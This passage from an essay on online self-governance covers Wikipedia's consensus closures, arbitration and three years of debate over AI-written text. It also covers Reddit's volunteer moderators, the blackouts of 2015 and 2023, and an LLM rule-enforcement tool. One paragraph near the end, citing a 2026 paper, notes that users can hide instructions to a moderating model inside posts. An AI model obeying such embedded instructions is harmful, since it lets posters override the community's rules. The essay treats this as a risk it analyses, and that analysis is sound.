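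3. A closer who took no part in the discussion reads it, gives little weight to arguments that contradict policy, and writes a statement of the result.
4. Anyone who thinks the closer misjudged the discussion takes it up with the closer first. If that fails, they can ask other editors to review the closure.
5. An editor changes the text of the policy page, and the new rule applies.

The closer has far more discretion than anyone who counted LambdaMOO's ballots. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, the closer should be an experienced editor who understands the core policies and has the community's trust, but doesn't have to be an administrator. Under the rules on Wikipedia's closure requests page, administrators may not overturn a closure just because the closer isn't one. In a review, people who took part in the original discussion comment in one section and everyone else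 in another, according to Wikipedia's RfC closure review banner. This makes it easy to see whether only the losing side is unhappy.

Closers have to judge how far they can depart from the numbers. In *Closing AFDs*, an essay on deciding whether to delete articles, Spartaz rejects simple vote counting. But he also thinks a closer would be foolish to let one well-argued comment defeat ten equally good ones on the other side because of a slight personal preference.

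Discussion works less well when there are several options. In 2022 a panel of three closers had to settle a multiple-choice question about people who create articles in bulk, but nobody had decided beforehand how to score the answers. Wikipedia's closing statement on article creation at scale (2022) calls leaving the scoring to the people who count "a recipe for disaster". The panel therefore asked for a seven-day runoff on whether to adopt one of the options, and that option passed.

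### Administrators, arbitrators and the Foundation

English Wikipedia has about 820 administrators, volunteers who can delete pages, lock them against editing and block people. They have no special say over what an article contains. A candidate normally faces a week of public questions and comments, and usually needs support from between 65 and 75 percent of those who take a side. Many editors found this so unpleasant that few applied. The community often appointed 40 to 50 administrators a month in 2005 and 2006, but only nine in the first half of 2012. In October 2024 it also tried elections by secret ballot, which produced 11 new administrators.

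The Arbitration Committee handles disputes that nobody else can resolve. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, created it in December 2003 and at first appointed its members after advisory elections. Editors now elect them every year, and the committee had 15 members in late 2025. Its decisions are binding, and it can ban editors or remove administrators.

The committee rules on how people behave and leaves the content of articles to other editors. In January 2025, for example, it banned eight editors, six described as pro-Palestine and two as pro-Israel, from articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict because of their conduct. The distinction between conduct and content can be hard to maintain, like the one LambdaMOO's wizards drew between technical and social decisions. After two historians accused a group of editors of distorting the history of Jews in Poland, the committee decided in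 2023 that misusing sources counts as misconduct. Arbitrators have to examine the content of the sources to apply that rule.

Wikipedia communities in other languages set up their own institutions and can abolish them. Spanish Wikipedia's editors suspended their arbitration committee at the end of 2008 and abolished it by a vote that ended in April 2009. The committee had been getting slower, with the average case taking 36 days in 2007 and 56 in 2008, according to *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (2014). It had also dismissed 90 percent of the cases brought by people who were not administrators, which tended to be complaints about administrators. LambdaMOO's users also disliked their arbitration system but could never agree on a replacement under the two-thirds rule, whereas Spanish Wikipedia's editors abolished theirs without replacing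 it.

The Wikimedia Foundation owns the servers and trademarks, employs the engineers and deals with courts and governments. Its terms of use bind every editor, and it can ban people from any of its sites. By convention it leaves articles and most rules to the volunteers. Volunteers and affiliated groups choose about half of its trustees, so they have some influence over the Foundation but do not control it.

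### Three years of argument over AI-written text

On December 6, 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT became public, an editor used it to draft a Wikipedia article called "Artwork title". Another editor who tried ChatGPT found the prose decent but the citations invented. Editors soon agreed that text from large language models (LLMs) threatened the encyclopedia, but they took more than three years to agree on a general rule.

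An early draft of a Wikipedia policy on large language models would have required editors to check a model's output for accuracy and disclose which model they had used. Other editors could have removed any text that broke the rule. The proposal is now marked as failed, with a notice that it did not win consensus within a reasonable time. Some editors in 2023 thought a ban would be too harsh, given how much time the tools could save.

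Willemien Froneman traced the debate from 2022 to 2025 through page histories, talk pages and requests for comment. Two comprehensive proposals failed although most people agreed there was a serious problem. Froneman calls this the "comprehensiveness trap", in which a rule that tries to cover everything gives people too many points to disagree on. Suppose a proposal has six clauses, each acceptable to 90 percent of editors, and objections to each clause are independent. Only 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, would accept all six. The proposal would probably fail, although any of its clauses might pass alone.

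The first rules to succeed were narrow. Editors kept finding AI-written articles, which researchers at Princeton estimated made up about 5 percent of 3,000 articles created in August 2024. A chatbot could write an article in seconds, but deleting one normally took a week of discussion. In August 2025 editors let administrators delete an article at once if it showed clear signs that a model had written it and nobody had checked it (404 Media, *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*). These signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user and references to books that don't exist.

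An RfC in October 2025 then produced a guideline that took effect on November 24. Its operative part was one sentence: "Large language models should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (Willison, 2025). The guideline did not cover existing articles, and many editors saw it as a placeholder.

A proposal to replace the placeholder with a fuller text failed, but the editor who closed the discussion also found consensus for better guidelines in the spirit of the draft. A ballot would have recorded only the defeat. From the closing statement, editors could also learn that they should try again and roughly what to write.

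By then more editors had become worried. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that more and more of the complaints to administrators were about AI text, and that editors felt overwhelmed. In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist, apparently an AI agent, wrote several articles and edited others. Ellia Lebleu, a founder of a volunteer group that cleans up AI text, proposed a new guideline. More than 40 editors joined the discussion, and they overwhelmingly supported the proposal, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The guideline took effect on March 20.

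The guideline bans using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reprinted the two exceptions. Editors may accept basic copyedits that a model suggests to their own writing, if they review the edits and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, told Adair that she liked the rule because it was simple and clear. David Lovett, a veteran editor, liked its spirit but did not think it was strict enough.

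This success partly supports Froneman's explanation. The March guideline bans much more than the November one, but it is still short and says little about how to detect AI text or punish people who add it. Editors had also tried two narrower rules first. But a change of opinion might have been enough on its own. In February 2026 editors of German Wikipedia voted on the same question, and a clear majority favored strict limits, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026). The two communities reached similar results within two months, although one weighed arguments and the other counted votes.

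Evidence about chatbot-written text helped the case for a ban. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors, had been checking their work since ChatGPT came out. In its report on 2025, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, it warned against pasting in a chatbot's output because the cited sources often did not support the text. Wikipedia already required that readers be able to verify what they read, so supporters of a ban could argue from a policy that everyone accepted.

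Editors have since had to enforce the rule. An automatic filter has flagged possible AI text since December 2025, and since September 2026 the editing software has warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden markings. The ban was still in force in October 2026, when Lebleu discussed the latest detection methods in *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

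None of these methods can prove who wrote a paragraph. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years complains of being falsely accused over an article that was mostly the editor's own work. The Arbitration Committee dismissed the complaint and the Foundation's safety staff rejected it. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, but a rule about how someone wrote a text is bound to produce some mistakes like this. A rule about whether the sources support the text would be easier to apply fairly, though checking every source takes much longer.

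### What the studies found

*Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (Im, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,316 requests for comment (RfCs) from seven years of English Wikipedia and found that about a third went unresolved. The study also included interviews with ten people who often closed RfCs. Common reasons for failure were too little interest, a badly worded question, or bickering so long that no closer wanted to read it all. A statistical model predicted with 75 percent accuracy which discussions would go stale, and it did almost as well using only the first week of each discussion.

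Some discussions need no closer because the answer is obvious to everyone, but Im and colleagues were concerned with those that would have benefited from a closure and never got one. The problem also exists on Wikidata, a database hosted by the Foundation. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) notes that some discussions there stay inactive for long periods, and that it is unclear how editors decide whether to close them.

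When a discussion ends without consensus, the existing rules normally stay in force. This protects editors from hasty changes, but it favors people who are content with the existing rules. After the first proposed LLM policy failed, English Wikipedia had no special rule for deleting AI-written articles until August 2025.

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia (those who make at least five edits a month) fell from a peak of more than 51,000 in 2007 to about 31,000 by the summer of 2013, Tom Simonite reported in *MIT Technology Review*. To find out why, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), read the first edits of newcomers from different years and sorted the vandals from those who were trying to help. The share of newcomers who meant well had been fairly stable since 2006, but experienced editors were undoing more of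 their work, often with semi-automatic tools designed to catch vandals. Well-meaning newcomers were less likely to stay if their edits were rejected.

Halfaker and colleagues also found that the rules had become harder to change. Newer editors, whom the rules were driving away, had the least say over them because their changes to policy pages were more likely to be undone.

The study was observational, and newcomers who make worse first edits may be more likely both to be rejected and to leave anyway. But TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated the parts of the analysis they could on hundreds of other wikis and found a similar pattern.

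Wikipedia's defenders point out that the decline leveled off in the following years, and that friendlier treatment helps. Morgan and Halfaker (2018) tested invitations to the Teahouse, a forum where volunteers answer beginners' questions, and found that invited newcomers were somewhat more likely to keep editing.

Some departures may even have improved the encyclopedia. Sverrir Steinsson (2023) argues in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* that editors who supported fringe theories lost early disputes over vague rules, then left or were thrown out. The remaining editors read the rules more strictly, and articles became more reliable. This is a good defense of the results, but it weakens the claim that consensus includes everyone, since editors agreed partly because those who disagreed were gone.

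The third criticism is that a small group takes over. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law", which holds that democratic organizations come under the control of a few people as they grow. Their study, the one Schneider cites, used the complete histories of 683 Wikia wikis. As a wiki grew, it became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing ones did more to control its policy pages and undid more of other people's edits.

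The sample did not include Wikipedia, although people often cite this as a finding about Wikipedia. Most wikis on Wikia were small and covered subjects such as a television series or a game, and few had anything like an elected arbitration committee. The slowdown in appointments on English Wikipedia does fit the pattern, but administrators there have to accept closures by ordinary editors, and the Arbitration Committee can remove administrators.

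Finally, old rules accumulate. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (Heaberlin and DeDeo, 2016) mapped almost 2,000 pages of rules and advice. Pages written by the earliest users, on principles such as neutrality and assuming good faith, still dominated the network 15 years later. *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias* (Hwang and Shaw, 2022) found similar patterns of rule-making across the five largest language editions, although each edition's rules had become more distinctive over time.

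Stable principles help a closer, who needs something to weigh arguments against. But a newcomer in 2026 has to follow rules that people settled before 2006, and has little chance of reopening them. Wikipedia does have an unusual policy, "Ignore all rules", which lets editors disregard any rule that prevents them from improving the encyclopedia. Joyce, Pike and Butler (2013) found that comments citing it carried extra weight in deletion debates. The policy probably helps experienced editors most, because they know when others will accept its use.

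### Who has the last word

Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, writing for Nieman Lab, say that Wikipedia resists vandalism surprisingly well, which is fair. They also describe it as "entirely community-governed", but this leaves out several conflicts in which the Wikimedia Foundation used its control of the servers or refused to give up power.

In 2014 the Foundation introduced Media Viewer, a new way of displaying images. Editors of German Wikipedia voted to turn it off by default, and an administrator changed the site's code to do so. On August 10 the Foundation reversed the change and created a new level of page protection, called Superprotect, that kept even administrators from editing a page. Close to a thousand people signed a letter of protest. The Foundation soon removed the protection from that page but did not abolish Superprotect until November 2015.

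The editors thought that showing pictures in a new window affected how people read their articles, but it also sounds like a technical question, and the Foundation treated software as its own responsibility. LambdaMOO's wizards had given up trying to separate technical questions from social ones in 1996. After Superprotect, the Foundation could still lock out administrators, since its engineers could write the feature again, but it knew the consequences of doing so.

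In June 2019, the Foundation banned an administrator known as Fram from English Wikipedia for a year. It did not let the community see the evidence or offer an appeal. Staff said they had to protect the people who had complained, but many editors thought the Arbitration Committee should have handled the case. Two administrators unblocked Fram, one after the other, and the Foundation suspended the first one's administrator rights. More than 20 administrators resigned.

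The Foundation then agreed to let the Arbitration Committee review the ban, using a partly redacted file. In September the committee found that the evidence did not justify the ban and lifted it, but also removed Fram's administrator rights. The elected committee had overturned the operator's decision, though only after the operator allowed it to.

In 2024 volunteers tried to put the division of power in writing with a draft Movement Charter, which would have created a Global Council with a formal role in running the Wikimedia projects. The charter needed approval from individual editors, affiliated groups and the Foundation's board. Among the individuals who took a side, 73 percent voted in favor (1,710 to 623). Affiliated groups approved it by 93 votes to 18. The board vetoed it, arguing that the draft did not make clear what the council would do better than existing bodies or how it would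 justify the cost.

Editors knew before they voted that the board had a veto, so the Foundation broke no promise. But the result shows that although editors can write thousands of pages of rules for themselves, they cannot adopt a rule that binds the Foundation without its consent.

Editors can still stop many of the Wikimedia Foundation's plans. In June 2025 the Foundation was preparing to test AI-written summaries at the top of articles. Only readers who opted in would have seen them, as Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation* points out. Editors objected at once, one of them calling it a "ghastly idea", and the Foundation paused the experiment the same month. There was no binding vote, but the Foundation depends on volunteers to write and maintain what it publishes.

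Editors don't defer to founders either. Two months later Wales suggested using AI to give writers feedback on their rejected draft articles. Editors turned the idea down after ChatGPT failed a basic test of Wikipedia's policies, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025).

Business decisions have stayed with the Foundation. Futurism reports that in January 2026 the Foundation signed deals with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to recover some of the costs of their collecting Wikipedia's text for their models. The volunteers who wrote that text could criticize the deals, but their procedures for deciding what goes into an article gave them no vote on the contracts.

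### The right to fork

If enough of Wikipedia's editors lost faith in the Foundation, they could copy the whole encyclopedia and continue it elsewhere, which gives them another source of influence that Facebook's users never had. Most of Wikipedia's text carries a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy, change and republish it, even for profit, as long as they give credit and release their version under the same license. The software is free to reuse too.

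The first serious fork happened in February 2002, before the Foundation existed. Wales's company, Bomis, paid for Wikipedia, and Larry Sanger, the other co-founder, mentioned that it might sell advertising on the site. Contributors to the small Spanish edition were already unhappy about how much control the Americans had. Led by Edgar Enyedy, many of them copied the articles to a server at the University of Seville and started Enciclopedia Libre Universal en Español. For a while the new site grew much faster than Spanish Wikipedia, which did not overtake it until 2004.

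Wales ruled out advertising. Wikipedia moved from a .com to a .org address later in 2002, and Wales set up the Foundation in June 2003. Enyedy argued in an interview with *Wired* that the fork had forced these changes. He had an obvious reason to say so, and editors in other languages had also opposed advertising. But the threat of another fork was credible after 2002, because one community had already left and taken most of its active contributors with it.

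Forking has become harder as Wikipedia has grown. Editors who leave can copy the text under its license, but they can't take the name, web address or search ranking, and they must persuade other editors and readers to follow. They also need money for servers. The volunteers who left Wikitravel, a commercially owned travel guide, solved that problem in 2012 by moving to the Wikimedia Foundation, which launched Wikivoyage with their content in January 2013. Editors leaving English Wikipedia would have no comparable host to move to.

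Copying Wikipedia's text without its community is much easier. Elon Musk's Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia that opened in October 2025, took some of its articles almost word for word from Wikipedia, as the free license allows. It did not adopt the Wikipedia editors' system of government. Grokipedia's readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the articles.

### Conditions for consensus

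Weighing arguments requires a standard. Wikipedia's standard comes from its editors' shared aim of writing a neutral encyclopedia that readers can check, so an editor who says "the source does not support this sentence" has given a reason that opponents must answer. LambdaMOO's users disagreed over whether it was a society or a game, so they had no shared aim by which one side could show the other that a proposal was wrong. Facebook's users and managers wanted different things from the same personal data, so no closer could have found the right answer in their comments.

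Closers also depend on the written record. Wikipedia keeps nearly every comment and every version of a page where anyone can read it, which lets reviewers check whether a closer summarized a discussion fairly. The record also saves work, as when Lebleu could build on a failed draft because the earlier closer had written down which part people liked.

The editors who make decisions are mostly the people those decisions affect. Those who backed the AI guideline would otherwise have had to spend their own time checking invented references. Because they work for free and can stop, the Foundation has a reason to listen to them. But this process leaves out nearly everyone who only reads Wikipedia. Readers who would have liked AI summaries had little influence in June 2025, when the loudest objections came from people who write articles.

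Discussion also works only when few people take part. At two minutes a comment, the editor closing a request for comment could read 40 responses in an hour and 20 minutes, but would need 1,350 hours to read the 40,500 comments that Facebook received before its June 2012 vote. English Wikipedia has more than 55 million registered accounts, and it can decide by discussion only because almost all of their owners stay out of almost every decision.

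Recruited participants can sway a discussion among 40 people more easily than a vote among millions. Wikipedia forbids "canvassing" (alerting selected editors to sway a result), and in December 2024 the Arbitration Committee banned two editors and restricted three others over it. Closers offer some protection, since they should give little weight to ten recruits who repeat one weak argument. But a recruiter would be hard to catch if the ten knew the policies well and argued separately and politely.

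## Relying on volunteer moderators, as Reddit does

Reddit, a discussion site that reported 116 million daily visitors in late 2025, is divided into communities on subjects such as science, gaming or funny pictures. Volunteer moderators run each community and can remove posts and ban people. Members cannot vote moderators in or out, whereas Wikipedia's contributors write rules for the whole encyclopedia and elect the committee that settles its worst disputes.

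### Who runs a community

At first Reddit's staff created every community, and users reported spam and abuse to them. In January 2008 the company began letting users create their own communities, as the researcher J. Nathan Matias recounts in *What Just Happened on Reddit?* (Social Media Collective, 2015). A community's founder becomes its first moderator and appoints others, who may appoint more. Some moderators recruit friends, while others advertise on a job board or take on interns.

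Reddit ranks a community's moderators by when they joined the team, and each can remove only those ranked lower. The founder can therefore remove any other moderator, but neither the members nor the other moderators can remove the founder.

Reddit's volunteer moderators have power only within the communities they moderate. *Are Proactive Interventions for Reddit Communities Feasible?* (2021) describes the powers reserved for the company's paid staff, who set rules for the whole site and can hide a user's posts from everyone, remove a community from search results and the front page, or ban it.

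Reddit delegates the running of each community to volunteer moderators, but the result is seldom democratic. Moderators may ask members what they want, and some hold votes, but nothing obliges them to do either or to obey the result. Users rather than staff make most of the decisions, as Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci recognize when they count Reddit as a return to the community governance of the early internet. But those users are a small group that picks its own successors, which Schneider calls implicit feudalism.

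The usual defense is that members can leave. Anyone who dislikes a community's moderators can start a rival community under another name, keep their account and still read the rest of Reddit. Members of r/marijuana did this when they fell out with its founder, and their new community, r/trees, became much larger than the original.

Leaving has the same drawbacks as forking Wikipedia, though, and members can't take the archive with them. If a rival subreddit succeeds, its founder gets the same unchecked powers the original founder had. Compuserve, an early commercial online service, paid its forum hosts according to traffic, which gave them a stronger reason to behave well than Reddit's moderators have, since those moderators lose no income when they drive members away.

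*Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure* compared members' public comments about their moderators across communities and found that the comments were far more positive in tiny communities than in huge ones. This fits the idea that exit works best where a group is small enough to move together, though small communities may also just have less to fight about.

### What the work is worth

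Moderators write the rules, remove spam, answer messages, host weekly discussions and program bots. Matias (2016) points out in *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* that they have to justify themselves to the company, their members and other moderators, and that these groups' demands can conflict.

Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, estimated how much time this takes. They used moderation logs, private records of each action a moderator performs, from 126 communities. Of these, 84 already published their logs through a bot. Li's team recruited the other 42, mostly by writing to 400 communities chosen at random, of which 36 agreed. The logs covered more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people. The estimate took five steps:

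1. A log shows when an action ended but not when it began. If a moderator removed one post at 12:00:00 and another at 12:00:20, Li and colleagues counted 20 seconds for the second.
2. If more than 60 seconds had passed, they assumed that the moderator had been doing something else. They then used that moderator's median time for the same type of action.
3. They worked out how each moderator's daily total related to things anyone can see, such as how busy the community was and how many comments the moderator had posted in an official capacity.
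4. They applied this relationship to all 21,522 moderators they identified as active in 2020. The total was 466 hours a day, or about 78 seconds per moderator.
5. They multiplied the hours by $20, the median hourly rate of American content moderators on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Over a year this came to $3.4 million, 2.8 percent of Reddit's revenue in 2019.

The same work would cost $1 million a year at $6 an hour, the median rate for moderators in the Philippines, and $4.4 million at the American mean of $26. The number of hours is a minimum, because the logs leave out messages to members, arguments among moderators, time spent programming bots and all work in private communities. In the sample, a tenth of the moderators did 68 percent of the work, while the median moderator spent ten seconds a day on it.

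*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements among moderators, cites the estimate as evidence that this hidden labor has economic value. The estimate could also encourage a company that wanted to do without volunteers, since 59 people working eight hours a day could cover 466 hours. Li and colleagues doubted that Reddit would replace all its volunteers, because the volunteers know their communities so well. The 59 employees would have to learn the customs of thousands of communities and be on duty whenever something went wrong in any of them. The volunteers' bargaining power comes mostly from their knowledge of their communities, and the estimate does not include the value of that knowledge.

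### The blackout of 2015

On July 2, 2015, Reddit fired Victoria Taylor, an employee who helped the moderators of r/IAmA arrange public interviews with well-known people. The moderators made r/IAmA private, so only people they approved could enter. Two of them later wrote that they hadn't meant to start a protest. Moderators of other Reddit communities made theirs private too, and many demanded better software and communication from the company.

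Moderators closed 2,278 communities. According to Matias's first analysis, *Moderator Solidarity on Reddit* (2015), these included six of the ten largest and 29 of the top 100, but only 5 percent of the top 20,000. A small share of moderators could therefore block a large share of the site.

For *Going Dark* (2016), Matias compared the communities that joined with the rest of the 52,735 then active. He also interviewed 13 moderators and posted his ideas for statistical tests on Reddit, so that moderators could tell him whether they seemed fair. His summary for the Social Media Collective (2016) lists what made a community more likely to join:

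- Its moderators had more work, or riskier work.
- It had more moderators.
- Its moderators also took part in "metareddits", communities for discussing Reddit itself.

Communities were less likely to join if they had few links to the rest of Reddit, or if their moderators took part more in the community's discussions. Matias's data can't establish why, but moderators who talk with their members every day may be more reluctant to lock them out.

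How much say members had in the decision varied by community. Some communities voted, but in many others Matias found no sign that moderators had raised the subject with members. In a few, one moderator closed the community alone, and fellow moderators reopened it and sometimes removed that moderator. Members complained that moderators were treating them the way Reddit treated moderators. Some communities that helped people in urgent need stayed open, and their moderators drew heavy criticism for it.

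Reddit's management began negotiating within hours. The interim chief executive, Ellen Pao, published an apology beginning "We screwed up" and made three promises, which VentureBeat summarized as better tools, a Moderator Advocate to improve communication, and an option to keep the old search function. Digital Trends quotes her pledge to "improve tools, not just promise improvements". MPR News' *Ellen Pao out as Reddit CEO* (2015) reports that Pao resigned on July 10 and Steve Huffman, a co-founder, returned to run the company. The moderators were not solely responsible for her departure, since users angry that Reddit had closed communities devoted to mocking fat people had started a petition against her weeks earlier.

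Matias concluded that the moderators had succeeded, and Reddit did meet their demands for tools and communication, at least on paper. But they gained no formal power over the company's later decisions, and Reddit could grant everything they did get without giving up much. Research from 2019 that Li and colleagues cite still found the tools inadequate.

Moderators used the tactic again in March 2021, when they shut hundreds of communities because Reddit employed a controversial former British politician. Robertson reported in *Major subreddits are going dark* that Reddit cut ties with the employee. This was another concession that was easy for the company to make.

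### The protest of 2023

In April 2023 Reddit announced new terms for its API, the interface through which outside software reads and writes posts, and later set high prices for heavy use. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for browsing Reddit, estimated he would owe about $20 million a year. Many moderators relied on apps like Apollo, which they preferred to Reddit's own. Reddit also wanted AI companies to pay for the text they collected from the site.

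*Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) reports that moderators made almost 7,000 communities private on June 12. Dataconomy (2024) puts the total for the protest at over 8,000. These communities had 2.8 billion subscriptions, counting a person once for each community joined, while the communities that closed in 2015 had 134.8 million. The site went down for a time, and Reddit blamed the number of communities closing at once. Techdirt's *Reddit Blackout Crashes The Site* (2023) described this as a sign that users held the power.

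Huffman told his staff that the blackout "will pass". *Reddit protest blackouts crushed* explains how the protest failed: most communities had committed to only two days, and moderators then disagreed about what to do next. Slashdot's *Thousands of Subreddits Remain Dark as Reddit Protests Approach Third Week* reports that 2,503 communities were still dark in late June, less than a third of the total. At least three of them had more than 20 million subscribers each.

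During the blackout, Reddit told moderators that if some members of a team wanted to reopen, it could change the team's ranking or remove senior moderators who opposed reopening. The company could therefore override the seniority rule, which had kept everyone else from removing founders. *Reddit's blackout*, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, argued that these threats would only remind moderators that they were unpaid.

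Some moderators reopened their communities but looked for other ways to hurt the company. A few labeled theirs "not safe for work", a category for pornography and other adult material where Reddit did not run advertisements. Pornography soon appeared in communities that had never allowed it, according to Newton, who edits the newsletter Platformer. Reddit removed the moderators of several of these communities. In r/pics, moderators asked members what the community should allow, and members voted to allow only pictures of the comedian John Oliver.

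Huffman compared the moderators to "landed gentry" and said that Reddit might let members vote them out. His complaint was accurate and much the same as Schneider's. But he raised it when he needed moderators to reopen their communities, and his plan would have made them answer to their members without making Reddit answer to anyone. The plan could also have backfired, because members who supported the protest could have voted to keep the moderators who led it.

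Such a vote would need an electorate, and it is hard to say who belongs to a Reddit community. Many subscribers never visit the community's page and only see its most popular posts in a personal feed. If all 20 million subscribers of a large community could vote, few would know what its moderators did, and a quorum would cause the same trouble as Facebook's did. If only frequent commenters could vote, most readers would have no say. Outsiders who disliked a community could also organize to join it and take it over, unless voting were limited to people who were active there before the election was called.

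The protest did not stop the charges. Apollo and several other apps shut down at the end of June, though Reddit exempted some noncommercial apps for blind users. A few moderators and members left for rival sites that no single company controls, but Smith (2023) noted that these were much smaller than Reddit. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) cites research which found that, after earlier departures, alternative sites struggled to offer as wide a range of communities. This makes it harder for users to leave Reddit than to move between its communities.

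### Why the larger protest won less

A strike puts pressure on a company when it expects to lose more from the strike than from giving in. Suppose closed communities would cost the company $1 million a day and meeting the strikers' demands would cost $20 million. A two-day strike would cost it $2 million, so it should refuse. A strike with no end date could cost more, but the losses would stop once the company reopened the communities itself. If it could find new moderators within a week, it would lose about $7 million at most, and refusing would still be cheaper.

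These figures are invented, but they help explain the difference between the two blackouts. In 2015 the moderators wanted apologies, tools and someone to talk to, so closing communities for even half a day was enough. In 2023 they wanted Reddit to give up a source of income, and most of them had announced in advance when they would stop. Reddit could also shorten the strike, since it owned the servers and could put anyone in charge of a community.

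A company's losses may also be smaller than they look from outside. Communities that stayed open in 2015 appear to have gained unusually many subscribers during the blackout, so some of the traffic may only have moved. My simple comparison of days and dollars also leaves out the harm done if replacement moderators let a good community decline. That harm would be gradual, though, and a company under pressure to end a strike may accept it.

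Moderators had more to lose than the two-day closure suggests, because those who refuse to reopen can lose a community they spent years building. Slashdot quotes a moderator of 80 communities who had volunteered for 11 years. He found Reddit's decision "really demoralizing", but he was organizing protests that stayed within Reddit's rules.

### Reddit closes the loophole

*From Volunteerism to Corporatization* (Schmitz and Samory, 2025) describes how Reddit changed from a loosely organized niche site into a large company with standardized rules. After 2023, two of the company's new rules made another blackout harder to organize.

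Since the fall of 2024, moderators have needed Reddit's permission to make a public community private, restrict who may post in it, or change its "not safe for work" label. Reddit exempted small and new communities, and moderators can still restrict posting for up to seven days, as Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy* (2024) explains. A Reddit vice president wrote that people had used the old system "to break the platform and violate our rules". Engadget's *Reddit policy changes make sitewide protests nearly impossible* notes that communities can no longer go private together unless Reddit lets them.

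The rule protects members, who in 2015 and 2023 often lost access to a community without anyone asking them. But moderators had also used the private setting as a last defense against hostile crowds from elsewhere on the site. They can still restrict posting for a week, which covers most emergencies, but they can no longer close a large community on their own authority, the one action that had gotten Reddit to negotiate.

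The second rule limits how many large communities one person can moderate. Huffman announced it in Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, arguing that "distinct communities require distinct leaders". From December 1, 2025, people already at the limit could not take on another large community, according to *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*. Since late March 2026, nobody may moderate more than five communities with over 100,000 weekly visitors each, a limit Reddit planned to phase in over six months. Reddit removes people who stay above the limit from the communities where they are least active. They can ask for an exemption or become advisors, who can see what moderators see but can't act on it.

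Reddit said the limit would affect about 0.1 percent of active moderators. Evotek's *Reddit Forces Mod Exits, Sparking Concerns Over Site Integrity and Misinformation* puts this at roughly 60 people, based on 60,000 daily active moderators in December 2023. Some moderators feared that communities would lose shared expertise.

The limit was reasonable, since a few people who appoint each other could otherwise control many of the site's largest communities, and members couldn't vote them out. But it also weakens moderators as a group. In 2015, communities were more likely to join the blackout if they shared moderators with others that joined. A person who moderates 20 large communities can spread a plan among them, and Reddit has now cut many of those connections. Spreading power among more people would have required the same cuts, so the effect on protests doesn't prove that Reddit intended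 to prevent them.

### When a model can do the work

In August 2026 Reddit opened a tool called Rules Hub to all newly created communities, after testing it in more than 700 (Loupia, 2026, *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs*). Reddit's older filter, Automod, mostly looks for particular words or patterns. Rules Hub gives a community's rules to a large language model, which judges whether a post breaks their "intent". A word filter enforcing a ban on medical advice might look for "dosage", while a model could also catch a comment telling someone to stop taking their pills. Moderators decide whether the tool only flags these posts or removes them automatically (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). The tool is optional, and Reddit plans to offer it more widely later in the year.

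Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, call this approach "policy-as-prompt". It is attractive because a moderator can change the policy by editing a sentence, without retraining a model. The researchers argue that this gives less control than it seems to, because the model puts instructions from the company that built it above the community's rules, and the community doesn't control those instructions. People can also hide instructions to the model inside a post.

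Neumann and colleagues worry more about how using a model would affect the moderators. Volunteers learn a community's customs by applying its rules and arguing over hard cases, and they revise the rules when the customs change. If a model takes over that work, the volunteers get less practice and notice fewer problems. They may also start to word their rules so that the model will understand them, or keep the wording secret so that members can't get around it. Members who appeal also need a person who can take responsibility for the decision, which a model can't do. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human moderators.

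The paper's argument is about risks, and it includes no measurements of how communities changed after adopting such tools. Better models should follow written rules more reliably, which would weaken the first objection. But volunteers have less reason to check the decisions of a more reliable model, so the second problem, their loss of skill, could get worse as the technology improves.

That loss would also reduce the moderators' bargaining power. When a team walked out in 2023, it took its knowledge with it, and Reddit had to find people willing to learn the job. If a team walked out after a year of refining its instructions for Rules Hub, it would leave much of that knowledge behind in writing. Reddit owns the software, so it could appoint two or three new moderators, or none for a while, and let the model keep applying the old rules. In the strike example, this would cut the time needed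 to reopen from a week to perhaps a day, and the company's maximum loss from $7 million to $1 million.

Some moderation work is harder to hand over to a model. A model applying last year's rules won't detect that members now want different ones, and people may not accept its decision in a bitter dispute. Somebody also has to start new communities and persuade others to join. Volunteers who do this work still have leverage over Reddit because they can withhold it, and so do the members who write the posts. But removing spam and obvious abuse makes up much of the logged work, and moderators can no longer count on Reddit needing them for it.

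The same technology could make it easier for groups to leave Reddit. Neumann and colleagues mention gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies whatever written policy it receives. OpenAI has published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A group that left could use such a model on its own server and would need fewer volunteers to keep out spam.

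## Appointing an outside board, as Meta did

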